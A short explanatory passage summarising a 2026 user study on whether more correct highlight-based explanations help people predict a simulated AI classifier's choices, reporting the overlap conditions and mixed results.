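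Even a correct explanation may not be enough for people to predict what an AI will choose. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people graphs of simulated data and asked which of two classes an AI would choose. Each graph had a highlighted area as an explanation. Depending on the group, the highlighting overlapped by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part of the graph that determined the answer. The researchers simulated both the data and the AI, so they knew exactly how correct each explanation was.

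People predicted the AI's choices less accurately when the highlighting had 70% or 55% overlap than when it had 100%, but reducing the overlap from 70% to 55% made no further difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. An explainer's lead on a benchmark may therefore make no difference to its users. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants did much better than guessing. Some participants who accurately predicted the AI's choices described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the AI had used.
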